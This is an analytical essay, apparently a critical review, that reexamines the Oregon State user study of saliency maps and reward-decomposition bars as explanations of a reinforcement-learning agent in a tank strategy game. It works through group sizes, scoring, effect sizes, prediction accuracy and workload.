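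Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, object to inferences of this kind. They reviewed 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps to make claims about how agents behave, 46 claims in total. All 46 treated the bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also suggested what the agent had learned or why it acted as it did. Only three had further experimental evidence. Some would be hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

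Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations by changing the game itself and checking whether the saliency maps changed as each explanation predicted. They made the maps with three methods, including one that hides whole objects.

The first explanation concerned Breakout. Good players make a tunnel through the bricks so that the ball can bounce around behind the wall, and the maps are often bright around the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright area should move with the tunnel when the researchers shift the tunnel sideways. They found that the brightness depended heavily on where the tunnel was, so a tunnel alone did not explain it. Greydanus and colleagues had interpreted their own Breakout maps as signs of tunnelling. The new test used a different agent, so it doesn't prove them wrong, but it shows that a map like theirs is not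 enough to settle the question.

The other two tests used Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. In the saliency maps, the score display was often as bright as the player's own character, which suggested that the agent was using the score to navigate. When the researchers altered the displayed score, the agent played worse, by an amount that depended on the type of alteration. So the score did affect the agent's play, but the maps looked much the same each time and gave little indication of when the agent would do badly.

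In the last test, measurements over 1,000 frames found no consistent relationship between enemies' distance from the player and their brightness. Moving the enemies closer or further away also made almost no difference to their brightness. People watching had thought that enemies got brighter as they came closer, which would make sense if the agent had learned to watch out for nearby enemies.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for coming up with ideas about an agent but can't confirm them. The hint-pixel experiment partly answers this, because its maps correctly highlighted the hint pixels. But Greydanus and colleagues had built the agents and already knew what the maps should show, so they could check them in a way that someone trying to understand an unfamiliar agent can't.

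The maps in the tank game avoid some of these problems. A blur or a grey patch produces a picture that could never occur in the game, so the network's response to it may mean little. Turning an enemy fort into a friendly one usually produces a situation that could occur, and changing the game itself is close to what Atrey and colleagues recommend. Their results may not carry over directly to the tank game, because they tested only two Atari games and their object maps hid objects rather than changing the objects' properties.

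Even these changes can be hard to interpret. Turning a city into a fort changes both whether the object can fight back and what type of reward it brings. If the estimate then shifts by 50 points, the saliency map doesn't show which difference caused the shift.

The tank game's maps also show changes in the agent's estimates, not in its choices. A participant who sees a bright fort on the health map might conclude that the agent prefers weak targets. Testing that properly would mean changing the fort's health and seeing whether the agent attacks something else. The researchers could have found the answer in their calculations, since they recomputed the estimates for every attack after each change, but the maps didn't show it.

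Anderson and colleagues made this kind of conclusion more likely by telling participants in the introduction that a saliency map was "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall". This comparison is inaccurate, though easy to grasp, because the agent's networks take in the whole game map at every decision. A bright fort means only that changing the fort would have changed an estimate. People tend to guess what someone intends from where that person is looking, and Anderson and colleagues wanted participants to infer the agent's intentions from the saliency maps in the same way. A participant could therefore read a saliency map as instructed and still misunderstand why the agent attacked.

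## The controlled experiment: how well participants described the agent

### Who took part and what they did

Anderson and colleagues ran the experiment in a laboratory at Oregon State University with 124 students, chosen from 208 who had answered an online survey. They excluded computer science majors and anyone who had taken a course in AI. The participants were therefore new to AI, but they were not representative of the public. About half (63) were studying engineering, and 97 had played RTS games for at least ten hours, the researchers' threshold for "gamers". Each participant received $20.

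Each session lasted about two hours and had one to six participants, spread around the room so they couldn't easily see one another's screens. It began with a 20-minute tutorial that included three practice decisions. Participants then worked through the 14 decision points, with 12 minutes for the first and eight for each of the others.

At each decision point, participants first saw only the map and the score. They clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack and wrote down why. They then saw what the agent attacked, along with any explanation their group received. The Saliency group saw saliency maps, the Rewards group saw reward bars, and the Everything group saw both. The Control group saw only the attack and its effect on the game.

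Everyone also answered two questions about any misbehaviour they had noticed. The Saliency group had to say which map was most important and why, the Rewards group did the same for the bars, and the Everything group did both. Answering these extra questions could itself have helped, because people learn more when they explain things in their own words. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, in *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, a 2021 look back at the Oregon State studies, call this self-explaining one of the pillars of effective learning. The Control group had no explanation to write about, so some of the other groups' advantage may have come from the questions rather than the maps or bars.

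The description score was based on the final task, in which participants described the steps in the agent's approach in a few sentences, with as much detail as they could.

### The size of the groups

Anderson and colleagues don't list the number of people in each group, but it can be worked out from the degrees of freedom in their statistical tests. A test of the Everything group has 29, one fewer than the number of people in it, so the group had 30 members. The comparison of Everything with Control has 59, two fewer than the number of people in the two groups, so Control had 31. A test of everyone except the Rewards group has 89, three fewer than the number of people in the other three groups. Those three groups therefore had 92 members, 31 of them in Saliency, and the remaining 32 of the 124 participants were in Rewards.

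The published percentages of gamers and engineering students confirm this. With these group sizes they correspond to whole numbers of people, which add up to the correct totals of 97 and 63:

| Group | Participants | Gamers | Engineering students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 31 | 26 (84%) | 12 (39%) |
| Saliency | 31 | 21 (68%) | 12 (39%) |
| Rewards | 32 | 24 (75%) | 19 (59%) |
| Everything | 30 | 26 (87%) | 20 (67%) |

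The researchers randomly assigned explanations to sessions, so everyone in a session was in the same group. People in the same session might have had similar scores for reasons unrelated to the explanations, for example if friends signed up together, but the statistical tests treated all 124 people as independent. This probably matters little, because the 55 sessions averaged just over two people each.

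### How the researchers scored the descriptions

Six researchers, two of whom had designed the agent, read the answers and marked anything that seemed to show how a participant understood the agent. The team turned these notes into a list of 18 kinds of statement and gave most of them a point value. Two researchers independently labelled a fifth of the answers and reached 90% agreement, and one researcher labelled the rest.

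The main items were:

| Statement about the agent | Points |
|---|---|
| It acts consistently | 25 |
| It tries to maximise its score | 25 |
| It attacks enemies rather than friends | 25 |
| It prefers large objects to small ones | 12.5 |
| It prefers objects with more health | 12.5 |
| It declines to attack enemy tanks, or does little to protect friends | +10 |
| It expects too many penalties if it stays alive | +10 |
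| It takes the future into account | +5 |
| It becomes reckless when it is about to die | +5 |
| It tries to preserve its own tank | −15 |
| It has some goal other than its score | −15 |
| It tries to preserve its friends | −5 |
| It concentrates on weak or small targets | −5 |

The first five rows cover the four basic ideas that the designers wanted the agent to follow, with the fourth split into size and health. An answer containing all of them earned 100 points, and extras could raise the score further. Most other misunderstandings lowered the score by five points each. The researchers tried several weights for the extras and deductions, and the comparison between groups hardly changed.

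The highest-scoring answer came from a participant in the Everything group, who wrote that the agent gave little weight to its own health and "assigned a positive point value to destroying itself", because it predicted that staying alive would force it to attack its allies, for a huge penalty. The participant said the agent therefore always attacked "the largest base with the most health" to take the most damage.

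Anderson and colleagues print a shortened version of the answer without its score. A generous reading of that version would give:

| What the participant wrote | Idea | Points |
|---|---|---|
| The agent always attacks one kind of target | Consistency | 25 |
| It gives outcomes point values and acts on them | Maximising its score | 25 |
| It expects a massive penalty for attacking allies | Enemies rather than friends | 25 |
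| It chooses the largest base | Large objects | 12.5 |
| It chooses the base with the most health | More health | 12.5 |
| It fears having to attack allies if it stays alive | Too many penalties expected | 10 |
| It considers the long term | The future | 5 |
| Total | | 115 |

A stricter marker might give 85. The scoring rules require a general statement that the agent prefers enemies to friends, but the answer only implies this, so 25 points are in doubt. The participant also thought that taking damage would benefit the agent's allies in the long run, which is close to claiming that the agent preserves its friends, a five-point mistake. The two researchers' high agreement suggests that they had agreed on how to handle such cases, but the score still depends on such judgements.

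The scoring also depends on what the designers wanted the agent to do, which didn't always match what participants saw. At the sixth decision point, the agent attacked the enemy with the least health. At two others it chose neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies. A careful observer could have doubted that the agent preferred healthy targets, but would have missed 12.5 points for leaving that preference out and lost another five for saying the agent preferred weak ones.

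### Everything against Control

The Everything group scored significantly higher than the Control group (F(1, 59) = 8.37, p = .005). F compares the variation between the groups with the variation within them. The p-value means that a gap at least this large would occur about five times in a thousand if the explanations made no difference.

Anderson and colleagues don't give the size of the gap, but it follows from their table of results. The table has a sum of squares of 7,847 for the difference between the groups. With groups of 30 and 31, this is the square of the gap between their averages, multiplied by 30 × 31 / 61:

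gap = √(7,847 ÷ 15.25) ≈ 23 points

The table also lists a within-group variance of 937.6, so the standard deviation is about 31 points. Dividing the gap by this gives an effect size (Cohen's d) of about 0.74. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 7 to 38 points.

A 23-point gap is nearly the value of one basic idea. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen member of the Everything group would outscore a randomly chosen member of the Control group about 70% of the time. But scores varied widely within each group, and the difference between the two groups accounts for only about an eighth of the total variation in their scores.

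The result remains statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Four groups can be paired in six ways, and multiplying the p-value by six gives .03. The result also agrees with the song-recommender study by Kulesza and colleagues, and it comes from a much larger sample than theirs.

### Were both explanations needed?

To separate the effects of the two explanations, Anderson and colleagues compared everyone who saw reward bars (Rewards and Everything) with everyone who didn't. Those who saw bars scored significantly higher (F(1, 122) = 6.45, p = .012). Those who saw saliency maps also scored higher than those who didn't, but the difference wasn't significant at the .05 level (F(1, 122) = 3.00, p = .086). Working back from these figures in the same way gives an average advantage of about 14 points for the bars and 9 for the maps.

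The 2019 abstract by Anderson and colleagues states that both explanations together "were needed to achieve a statistically significant improvement" over Control. The longer 2020 report and Dodge and colleagues (2021) make the same claim. It may be accurate about which groups did significantly better than Control. But it doesn't imply that neither explanation works without the other, though it's easy to read it that way.

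With about 31 people in each group, an explanation had to raise the average score by roughly 15 points to differ significantly from Control. Suppose the bars add 14 points and the maps add 9, whether or not people see the other explanation. Neither alone would reach significance, but together they would add 23 points and reach it. A significant result would therefore require both explanations, even though each raises scores by itself.

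The pooled results fit this account, but they can't confirm it. Here are two sets of invented averages, measured in points above Control:

| | Control | Saliency | Rewards | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each explanation works separately | 0 | 9 | 14 | 23 |
| Most of the benefit comes from the combination | 0 | 0 | 5 | 23 |

In both rows, people who saw bars score 14 points more on average than people who didn't, and people who saw maps score 9 points more, so the pooled comparisons would be the same.

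To tell the two rows apart, we would need to know how much the maps add for people who already have the bars. In the first row the maps add 9 points with or without the bars, and in the second they add 18 points with the bars and nothing without them. Anderson and colleagues don't report a test of this difference. They also don't report a direct comparison of Everything with Rewards, so they haven't shown that adding maps to the bars improved people's descriptions. A test might not have distinguished the rows, because with groups this small, the benefit of the maps with and without the bars would have to differ by about 22 points to be significant, and in the second row it differs by only 18.

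Another problem with the design is that the Saliency group saw one row of maps, for the action the agent chose, while the Everything group could see four rows. If the Everything group did better than the separate effects of maps and bars would predict, the additional maps could be the reason, rather than the combination of maps with bars.

People who saw both the saliency maps and the reward-decomposition bars described the agent better than people who saw neither, and the bars probably contributed. It is unclear how much the maps contributed or whether their effect depended on the bars. Dodge and colleagues concluded more cautiously that, overall, no combination of explanations was a clear winner.

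### Did the reward bars teach people what to write?

Of the 62 participants who saw reward bars, 36 (58%) mentioned that the agent tries to maximise its score. Only 10 of the 62 who didn't see the bars (16%) mentioned this, and the difference is far too large to put down to chance.

This idea was worth 25 points, so the difference of 42 percentage points raised the average score of the people with bars by about 10.5 points. Their total advantage was about 14 points, which means this one idea may account for roughly three-quarters of the bars' effect on the description score.

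The bars showed participants 14 times that the agent chose the attack with the highest predicted score, so the idea was hard to miss. One participant in the Everything group wrote that "whichever overall value is greater will be the action that the agent takes". This describes very well how the agent chooses, but it is true of any agent that picks the action with the highest Q-value, in any game, and it doesn't help predict which fort this agent will attack.

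Someone in the Control group could have known just as much about the agent's goal without writing it down. The score was on the screen throughout, and a person who took it for granted that the agent wanted points might have concentrated on which targets it preferred. Consider two invented answers:

- "It always attacks the enemy that will bring it the most points."
- "It always attacks enemies, and it usually goes for big forts with a lot of health."

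Both would earn 75 points, the first for consistency, enemies and score, and the second for consistency, enemies, size and health. The second is probably more useful for predicting the next attack, but it takes more observation to write. Someone who has seen the bars can take most of the first from the display.

The effect still matters, because the agent does maximise its score, and an explanation is supposed to teach people things they wouldn't otherwise have known. If participants learned this from the bars, the explanation succeeded. But the score for participants' descriptions can't distinguish people who understood the idea well enough to use it from people who repeated the display's wording. Prediction accuracy, which the next section covers, doesn't depend on wording.

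There was also some risk of bias in the marking, because answers that mentioned rewards or maps could reveal a participant's group even to a marker who hadn't been told. With clear rules and high agreement this may not have mattered much, but some rules left room for interpretation, as the sample answer shows.

### The agent's "paranoia"

Anderson and colleagues call the agent's inflated estimates of harm to its friends "paranoia", left over from its random attacks in training. The trained agent apparently never attacked a friend if it had any other option, but in many cases its estimates for harm to friends were strongly negative even for attacks on enemies.

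This false loss isn't always the same for every attack. It lies in the future, so it counts more heavily against attacks that keep the tank alive. Take the earlier example, in which random attacks on friends cost an average of 7.5 points per turn. If an attack lets the tank survive for one more turn, its estimate includes a false loss of 0.9 × 7.5, or about 7 points. If another attack lets it survive for four more turns, the false loss is:

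7.5 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴) ≈ 23 points

The safer attack therefore has an unfair handicap of about 16 points. Surviving also gives the agent more chances to attack enemies, which may outweigh the handicap, but the handicap could determine which of two similar attacks the agent chooses. The participant with the highest-scoring answer had worked out a very similar problem from the explanations.

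Only eight participants described the agent's paranoia, and all eight had seen reward bars. If the bars had made no difference, the chance of all eight coming from the groups with bars would have been about one in 300. One of the eight wrote that the AI seemed "afraid of what might happen if a map is generated" with four friendly forts, where it could do a lot of damage to its own side.

This is good evidence that the bars can reveal something that watching the agent doesn't. It is weaker evidence of how the groups compare in ability, because participants without bars had little chance of finding the flaw. The paranoia was in the agent's estimates for harm to friends, which these participants never saw, and they saw only an agent that sensibly attacked enemies.

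Even with the bars, 54 of 62 people didn't mention the agent's fear. Some may have noticed it but left it out because the question asked for the steps in the agent's method, not its faults. Others may have seen the negative bars and found them reasonable. The rules allowed a map with only friends on it, so being wary of one might look like good planning. To recognise that the expected loss was too large, a person would need to know how rarely the agent would harm a friend, or that its estimates still included random attacks it no longer made. The eight participants who described the fear earned points for doing so, but may not have realised it was unfounded.

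### Recklessness and looking ahead

When the tank's health was low near the end of a task, the agent tended to go on what Anderson and colleagues call "suicide" missions. Fifteen participants wrote that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, and ten of them had seen saliency maps. One member of the Saliency group observed that if the agent couldn't destroy anything, it would "throw itself to wherever it thinks it will deal the most damage".

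The researchers see this as a particular strength of the maps, which is plausible because a bright tank on the health map could draw attention to its condition. But about half of all participants saw maps, so seven or eight of the fifteen would be expected to come from those groups even if the maps had no effect. Ten did, and chance alone would produce ten or more about one time in eight. Unlike the paranoia, this behaviour was also visible in the game itself, so people without maps could notice it, and five of them did.

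Much the same applies to the 13 people who wrote that the agent considers its future score and not just the points available now. Nine of them had seen reward bars, a split that chance would also produce about one time in eight. Anderson and colleagues chose these four ideas (score, future, paranoia and recklessness) from a list of 18 because they showed interesting differences between the groups. Among 18 ideas, a few will probably differ by chance. The differences for score and paranoia are still large enough to take seriously, but those for future and recklessness are better treated as ideas for another experiment.

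### Gaming and engineering experience

Anderson and colleagues also checked whether participants' backgrounds affected their descriptions. The correlations below run from −1 to 1, where a positive number means that people with that background tended to score higher:

| Group | Gaming and description score | Engineering and description score |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Saliency | 0.31 | 0.10 |
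| Rewards | −0.02 | −0.14 |
| Everything | −0.19 | −0.10 |

Engineering students made up 63% of the people who saw reward bars and 39% of those who didn't, which could have given the bars an undeserved advantage. But this imbalance can't explain much of the main result. In the Control group, the correlation of 0.25 between studying engineering and score corresponds to a lead of roughly 16 points for engineers, assuming the usual spread of scores. Even if engineers in the Everything group had the same lead, that group's larger share of engineers would account for only about 4 of the 23 points between the groups. The correlation in the Everything group was actually slightly negative.

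Gaming experience made more difference. In the Control group, the correlation of 0.44 corresponds to a lead of about 37 points for gamers, larger than the gap between Everything and Control. The lead was about 20 points in the Saliency group and disappeared among participants who saw reward bars.

One explanation is that experienced players already think in terms of points and trade-offs, and the bars gave everyone else the same way of looking at the game. The saliency maps could show newcomers which objects mattered, but not what the agent stood to gain or lose. However, the Control group had only five people without gaming experience and the Everything group had only four, so a couple of unusual answers could have produced much of the pattern.

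The researchers didn't adjust the scores for gaming experience because they considered gamers spread evenly enough across the groups. But the Saliency group had the smallest share of gamers, at 68% compared with 84% in Control. If gaming experience added between 20 and 37 points to the scores of people without bars, this difference would have lowered the Saliency group's average by about 3 to 6 points relative to Control and made the maps look less helpful than they were. The averages may also hide how much the bars helped beginners, who had the most to learn from them but made up less than a quarter of the participants.

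## The controlled experiment: how well participants predicted the next move

People who saw both explanations described the agent better than people who saw neither, but they weren't reliably better at predicting its next move. Anderson and colleagues report prediction accuracy for each of the 14 decisions, and each of the four groups, including Control, was the most accurate at several of them.

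### What the task measured

Participants earned a point only if they clicked on the object that the agent then attacked. They saw each explanation only after predicting, so the reward bars could not reveal the answer, and the task measured what they had learned from earlier decisions. At the first decision point they had seen only the three practice decisions, so those results provide little evidence about the explanations.

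Someone who clicked at random on one of four objects would be right 25% of the time. Anyone who had noticed that the agent attacks enemies could do better by ignoring the friends. On the first map, which had two enemies and two friends, this knowledge alone would raise the chance of a correct guess to 50%. The fifth map had only one enemy, and nearly everyone was right. On a map with three enemies, a group that scores below 25% is doing worse than people who guess among the enemies, so its members are probably following a rule that doesn't fit the agent.

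Most of the decisions fall into four patterns, with decision 3 in two of them:

| Decision points | Result |
|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 and 13 | At least 75% of Control were right without any explanation |
| 6, 9 and 11 | Control was the most accurate group and Everything the least |
| 10 and 12 | No group did better than 25%, though Everything did best |
| 3, 4 and 7 | There was an enemy tank on the map, and the two groups with reward bars did best |

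Anderson and colleagues found no evidence that any group improved during the session. People may still have learned something, because everyone saw the decisions in the same order and harder maps later on could have hidden some improvement. But the maps were equally hard for all four groups, so people who were learning steadily from the explanations should have pulled ahead of Control as the session went on. Instead, Control was the most accurate group at decisions 9 and 11, after the other groups had seen eight and ten explanations.

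### Decision 6: a simple rule that worked

At the sixth decision point, the agent attacked the enemy with the least health, which was in the second quadrant. One Control participant predicted this "because it is the lowest health of all of the enemy objects". A participant in the Everything group chose the fourth quadrant, reasoning that the agent considers its own health first, then whether an object is a friend or an enemy, and that it "attacks enemies with more HP [health points]".

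Anderson and colleagues think the Everything group had too much information, while simpler reasoning was enough for the Control group (the next section covers the evidence). The two answers also suggest another explanation, that the Everything participant had learned the rule the designers intended. That rule led to the wrong prediction here, even though it earned points in a written description. The opposite rule lost points there but led to the right prediction.

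The simple rule wasn't reliable either. The same Control participant expected the agent to attack an enemy tank partly because the tank had low health, and Anderson and colleagues cite this as an example of misunderstanding the agent. Control may have done well at decision 6 because a common rule of thumb happened to fit that map.

### Decision 10: the fort in the middle

At the tenth decision point there were three big forts, apparently all enemies, with different amounts of health. The agent attacked the one in the first quadrant, which had neither the most nor the least health. All 32 people in the Rewards group got this wrong. If they had been guessing among the three forts, the chance of all of them being wrong would have been about one in 430,000, so they must have had reasons for avoiding the right answer. One wrote, "Lowest HP out of the 3 big fort."

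It is easy to see how this could happen. Someone who thinks the agent wants a quick kill will choose the weakest fort, and someone who thinks it wants the most points will choose the strongest. Neither will choose the middle one. But the agent adds the points from this attack to the points it expects afterwards, and the sum can be highest in the middle. With invented numbers:

| Target | Reward from this attack | Reward expected afterwards | Q-value |
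|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest fort | 160 | 10 | 170 |
| Middle fort | 140 | 50 | 190 |
| Weakest fort | 115 | 65 | 180 |

If the tank were healthier, the agent might predict 40 points instead of 10 after attacking the strongest fort. That attack would then be worth 200, and the agent would choose it.

One of the few Everything participants who got decision 10 right thought the agent would pay more attention to the tank's health and choose the first quadrant, which would "give it enough benefit but also maintain its HP". Anderson and colleagues suggest that the Rewards group needed saliency maps to see how much the tank's health mattered. In 2019 they wrote that its health "was key" to this decision, but in 2020 only that it "might have been".

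The Saliency group had maps and did no better than 25%. In the Everything group, at most seven of the 30 participants were right, so combining the two explanations helped only a few of them, if it helped at all. Their comments show that a person could combine the explanations successfully, but not that most people would.

### The enemy tanks

Decisions 3, 4 and 7 are the best evidence that the reward bars helped people predict the agent's next move. At all three, participants who had seen the bars were more accurate than those who hadn't. Each map had an enemy tank. At decision 4, the tank was attacking a friendly city. Many participants expected the agent to defend the city or destroy the tank, which had the least health of any enemy, but the agent attacked a different enemy.

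Anderson and colleagues conclude that the agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy to attack. This is probably because none of its six reward types covered tanks, so it had no estimate of the points for damaging or destroying one. A participant with reward bars could see that attacking a tank had a low predicted reward and attacking a fort had a high one. One Rewards participant understood this, writing that destroying an enemy base "will give you more point than destroying a tank".

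Decision 3 adds little to this evidence, although the bar groups did best there too. The agent attacked the tank, which was the only enemy on the map, and anyone who knew that the agent prefers enemies could have predicted this. This was also the first of the 14 maps to include an enemy tank, so participants had not yet had much chance to learn how the agent treats them. The remaining evidence comes from decisions 4 and 7, where most participants predicted wrongly, even in the groups with bars. By decision 7, these groups had already watched the agent pass over a tank and seen the bars for that choice, but no more than a quarter of any group predicted correctly.

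The published figures for decision 4 are also inconsistent. Anderson and colleagues report that 77% of the 124 participants were wrong, which would mean that 28 or 29 were right. But they also report that only 19 were right, which would mean that 85% were wrong. According to both the 2019 and 2020 reports, 68% of these 19 people (13) had seen reward bars.

19 may be the number of people with bars who were right, since it is 68% of 28. But then 31% of the people with bars would have been right, and both reports put every group at or below 25% for this decision. At least one of the figures must be wrong. The 2020 report also illustrates the correct answers with a comment that "the only logical decision is to remove the threat" from the tank, which is an argument for the wrong answer.

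Participants with bars did better on either count, but the strength of the evidence depends on which count is correct. If 13 people with bars and six without predicted correctly, chance alone would give the group with bars a lead at least this large about one time in 15. If the numbers were 19 and nine, this would happen less than one time in 30.

### Did the situations cancel out?

Anderson and colleagues didn't report a test of overall accuracy. They argue that explanations helped participants in some situations and hindered them in others, so combining all the decisions would have cancelled out these effects. Instead, they looked at individual decisions and read participants' comments to work out what had happened.

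A Pac-Man study, *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), gives this idea some support. People who saw saliency maps of the game's objects predicted the agent's moves correctly 58.0% of the time, compared with 56.5% for people who saw plain screenshots, a difference that was not significant. But in ten separate test situations, the saliency group was significantly more accurate in two and the screenshot group in one. None of these three differences would remain significant after a strict correction for running ten tests. Still, chance alone would produce three or more significant differences only about one time in 90, so the maps probably helped in some situations and hurt in others.

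Anderson and colleagues didn't test the individual decisions in this way, and the percentages are imprecise because each group had only about 31 people. When about half the people in two groups are right, the groups have to differ by roughly 25 percentage points for the difference to be significant. With smaller differences, one group can easily come first and another last by chance.

If the explanations made no difference and the order of the four groups at each decision were random, Control would come first and Everything last at one decision in 12 on average. The chance of this happening at least three times in 14 decisions, as it did at decisions 6, 9 and 11, is about 10%. But there are 12 possible combinations of first and last group, and the chance that at least one of them would turn up three or more times is about 85%.

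The 10% figure applies to someone who expected beforehand that two explanations would overload people, and the 85% figure to someone looking through the results for any pattern. Anderson and colleagues had as much reason to expect two explanations to help people as to overload them, because they followed the principles that explanations should be complete but should not overwhelm the user.

The tank pattern is harder to put down to luck. By luck alone, the two groups with bars would take the top two places at any one decision one time in six, and at all three tank decisions one time in 216, or one in 36 if decision 3 doesn't count. The researchers noticed what the decisions had in common only after seeing the results, and with so many features on each map, they might have found something else that the successful decisions shared. However, the missing reward type is a good reason for bars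 to help with tanks in particular, and there is no comparable explanation for decisions 6, 9 and 11.

An overall test would be useful even if the effects did cancel out, because someone who has to predict an agent in a mixture of situations wants to know whether an explanation helps on balance. An explanation that helps at decision 4 and hurts by the same amount at decision 6 doesn't help on balance, at least for that mixture. Researchers can also test whether the differences between groups vary across decisions by more than chance would produce. Anderson and colleagues don't report such a test, which would have directly addressed the claim that explanations suit different situations.

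### Giving credit for near misses

Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024), a team that included three of the original researchers, later reanalysed the predictions in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*. They thought that marking every answer right or wrong might have hidden real differences, because predicting the agent's second choice scored no better than predicting its last. So they used the agent's own estimates to measure how far each prediction was from the right one.

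At the first decision point, the agent's Q-values for the four possible attacks were 31, −28, −284 and −313. A participant's prediction could score as follows:

| Predicted attack | Q-value | Right or wrong | Loss in rank | Loss in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's first choice | 31 | Right | 0 | 0 |
| Second choice | −28 | Wrong | 1 | 59 |
| Third choice | −284 | Wrong | 2 | 315 |
| Fourth choice | −313 | Wrong | 3 | 344 |

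The large drop after the second choice probably reflects the difference between attacking an enemy and attacking a friend, since the map had two of each. Participants who picked the second choice had understood something about the agent, but the original scoring gave them no credit.

Koujalgi and colleagues added up each participant's losses over all 14 decisions and compared the groups. They found no significant differences, whether they measured losses by rank (p = .59) or by value (p = .87). They also built a statistical model that used participants' groups and features of the maps, such as whether there was an enemy tank, to account for the predictions. A procedure that removes the least useful variables from the model removed group first.

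So the lack of an overall difference doesn't seem to result from the all-or-nothing scoring. Neither the losses nor the model can show whether the effects cancelled out. The losses were totals over all the decisions, and the model included groups and map features but no combinations of them, so it couldn't detect an advantage that the bar groups had only on maps with tanks.

Another of their measures compared the order of a group's votes at each decision with the agent's order of preference. The Everything group had the best score, or tied for it, at ten of the 14 decisions, compared with eight each for Control and Saliency and seven for Rewards. This is weak evidence for showing both explanations, because many of the scores were tied. The published values for Saliency and Rewards are also identical at 13 of the 14 decisions, which could be a copying error. The scores also don't always match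 accuracy. At decision 6, Control made the most correct predictions but had the lowest score.

### Better descriptions without better predictions

The Everything group's average description score was about 23 points higher than the Control group's, or roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation. The two groups' predictions showed no comparable difference. Several explanations are possible, and more than one may be right.

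The experiment may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. Suppose participants' totals had a standard deviation of two correct predictions out of 14. The Everything group would then need to average about one more correct prediction than the Control group for the difference to be significant. The tests by Koujalgi and colleagues would probably have detected an improvement of 1.5 correct predictions (three-quarters of a standard deviation), but they could easily have missed an improvement half that size. The results therefore count against a large benefit but don't rule out a small one.

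Fourteen decisions may also have been too few, especially as many could reveal little difference between the groups. At decisions 2, 3, 5 and 13, most people were right without any help. At 4, 7, 10 and 12, most people in every group were wrong. Participants made the first of the remaining six before seeing any explanations outside the tutorial. Koujalgi and colleagues point out that partial credit can't fix this when people really cluster on the same answer. Nearly everyone should get an obvious decision right, however the researchers score it.

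The agent may have been hard to predict. No short rule about health fits its choices at both decision 6 and decision 10. Participants couldn't see its estimates for a new map, and it overestimated the risk of harming its friends, which may have decided its choice between similar targets. An agent that doesn't follow the obvious rules would explain why all four groups did so badly at decisions 10 and 12, which noise alone wouldn't.

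Finally, the two measures may depend on different knowledge. Much of the reward bars' effect on descriptions came from the idea that the agent maximises its score, which doesn't help participants choose between three enemy forts. But in the tank decisions, the bars showed something specific about what the agent values, and participants who had seen them did best on those decisions.

Participants' backgrounds are another hint that prediction accuracy and the description score measure different things. In the Control group, gaming experience had a correlation of only 0.09 with prediction accuracy, against 0.44 with the description score. Experienced players may have been better at writing about strategy without being better at guessing what this agent would do. With only 31 people in the group, though, the difference between the correlations could be due to chance. Comparing each participant's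 two scores would be a more direct check, but Anderson and colleagues don't report how the scores were related.

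## Why both explanations together helped less than expected: reasons, time and workload

Anderson and colleagues attribute the Everything group's poor predictions at decisions 6, 9 and 11 to too much information. The experiment also recorded three things that can be used to test this idea: how long people spent on each decision, how demanding they found the session, and the reason they wrote for each prediction.

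Participants predicted each decision before seeing its explanation, so the bars and maps couldn't distract them while they predicted. If the explanations overloaded them, it must have happened earlier, while they were studying the explanations of previous decisions.

### Three kinds of mental effort

The researchers' account of overload comes from cognitive load theory, which educational psychologists use to study how people learn with a limited working memory. It divides mental effort into three kinds:

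- **Intrinsic load** is the effort the problem itself requires, such as weighing four targets against the tank's remaining health.
- **Germane load** is the effort of learning what an explanation contains and applying it, such as working out why the bars for friendly forts are so negative.
- **Extraneous load** is effort spent on something other than the problem, such as hunting through rows of saliency maps for the one that matters.

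Anderson and colleagues regard intrinsic and germane load as valuable or at least necessary. Only extraneous load is purely harmful, because it uses energy a person could have spent on the problem.

The distinction is hard to apply to data. *A Dual-SOM Learner Model of Instructional Efficiency within Cognitive Load Theory* (2026), which describes a computer model of learners, points out that good performance with little effort may mean that the material imposes little extraneous load, or that it imposes a lot but the problem is easy. More extraneous load also doesn't always mean less learning. In *Impact of Multimodal and Conversational AI on Learning Outcomes and Experience* (2026), a study of people learning biology, one group had more extraneous load than another but learned about as much.

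### How demanding participants found it

After the last decision, participants filled in the NASA-TLX (Task Load Index), a standard workload questionnaire with six 21-point scales for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and success.

The two groups with reward bars reported more mental demand than the Saliency group (t(90) = 2.73, p = .007), a difference of about half a standard deviation (Hedges' g = 0.54). Anderson and colleagues chose this comparison after a plot had suggested that the bars were mentally demanding, which makes a low p-value easier to get. But the difference remains significant under Scheffé's method, a strict correction that allows for every possible comparison among the three groups and raises the p-value to about .03.

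The researchers describe the extra demand as something people had to accept to gain a more nuanced understanding. Some of it may have been the effort of learning, since people who saw bars also wrote better descriptions. A single rating of mental demand can't separate that effort, called germane load, from effort wasted on a confusing display.

The comparison is also weak evidence about the effect of combining explanations, because it groups Rewards with Everything. It leaves out Control too, so it doesn't show that the bars made the session more demanding than having no explanation, and they may not have. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), people who received explanations of an agent reported a lower overall workload on the same questionnaire than people who received none, and took about as long.

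### Did two explanations cost more than their sum?

People with two explanations should need more time than people with one. Overload would be a better description if they needed more time than the two explanations cost separately. Anderson and colleagues estimated this by starting with the Control group's average time and adding the extra time that the Saliency and Rewards groups each took:

expected time = Control + (Saliency − Control) + (Rewards − Control) = Saliency + Rewards − Control

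Suppose that Control took 3.0 minutes over a decision, Saliency 3.8 and Rewards 4.2. Adding the extra 0.8 and 1.2 minutes to Control's time gives an estimate of 5.0 minutes for the Everything group. In the experiment, the Everything group took longer than the estimate calculated this way at all 14 decision points. It also ran out of time 17 times (about 4% of its decisions), compared with 10 times for the other three groups together (less than 1%).

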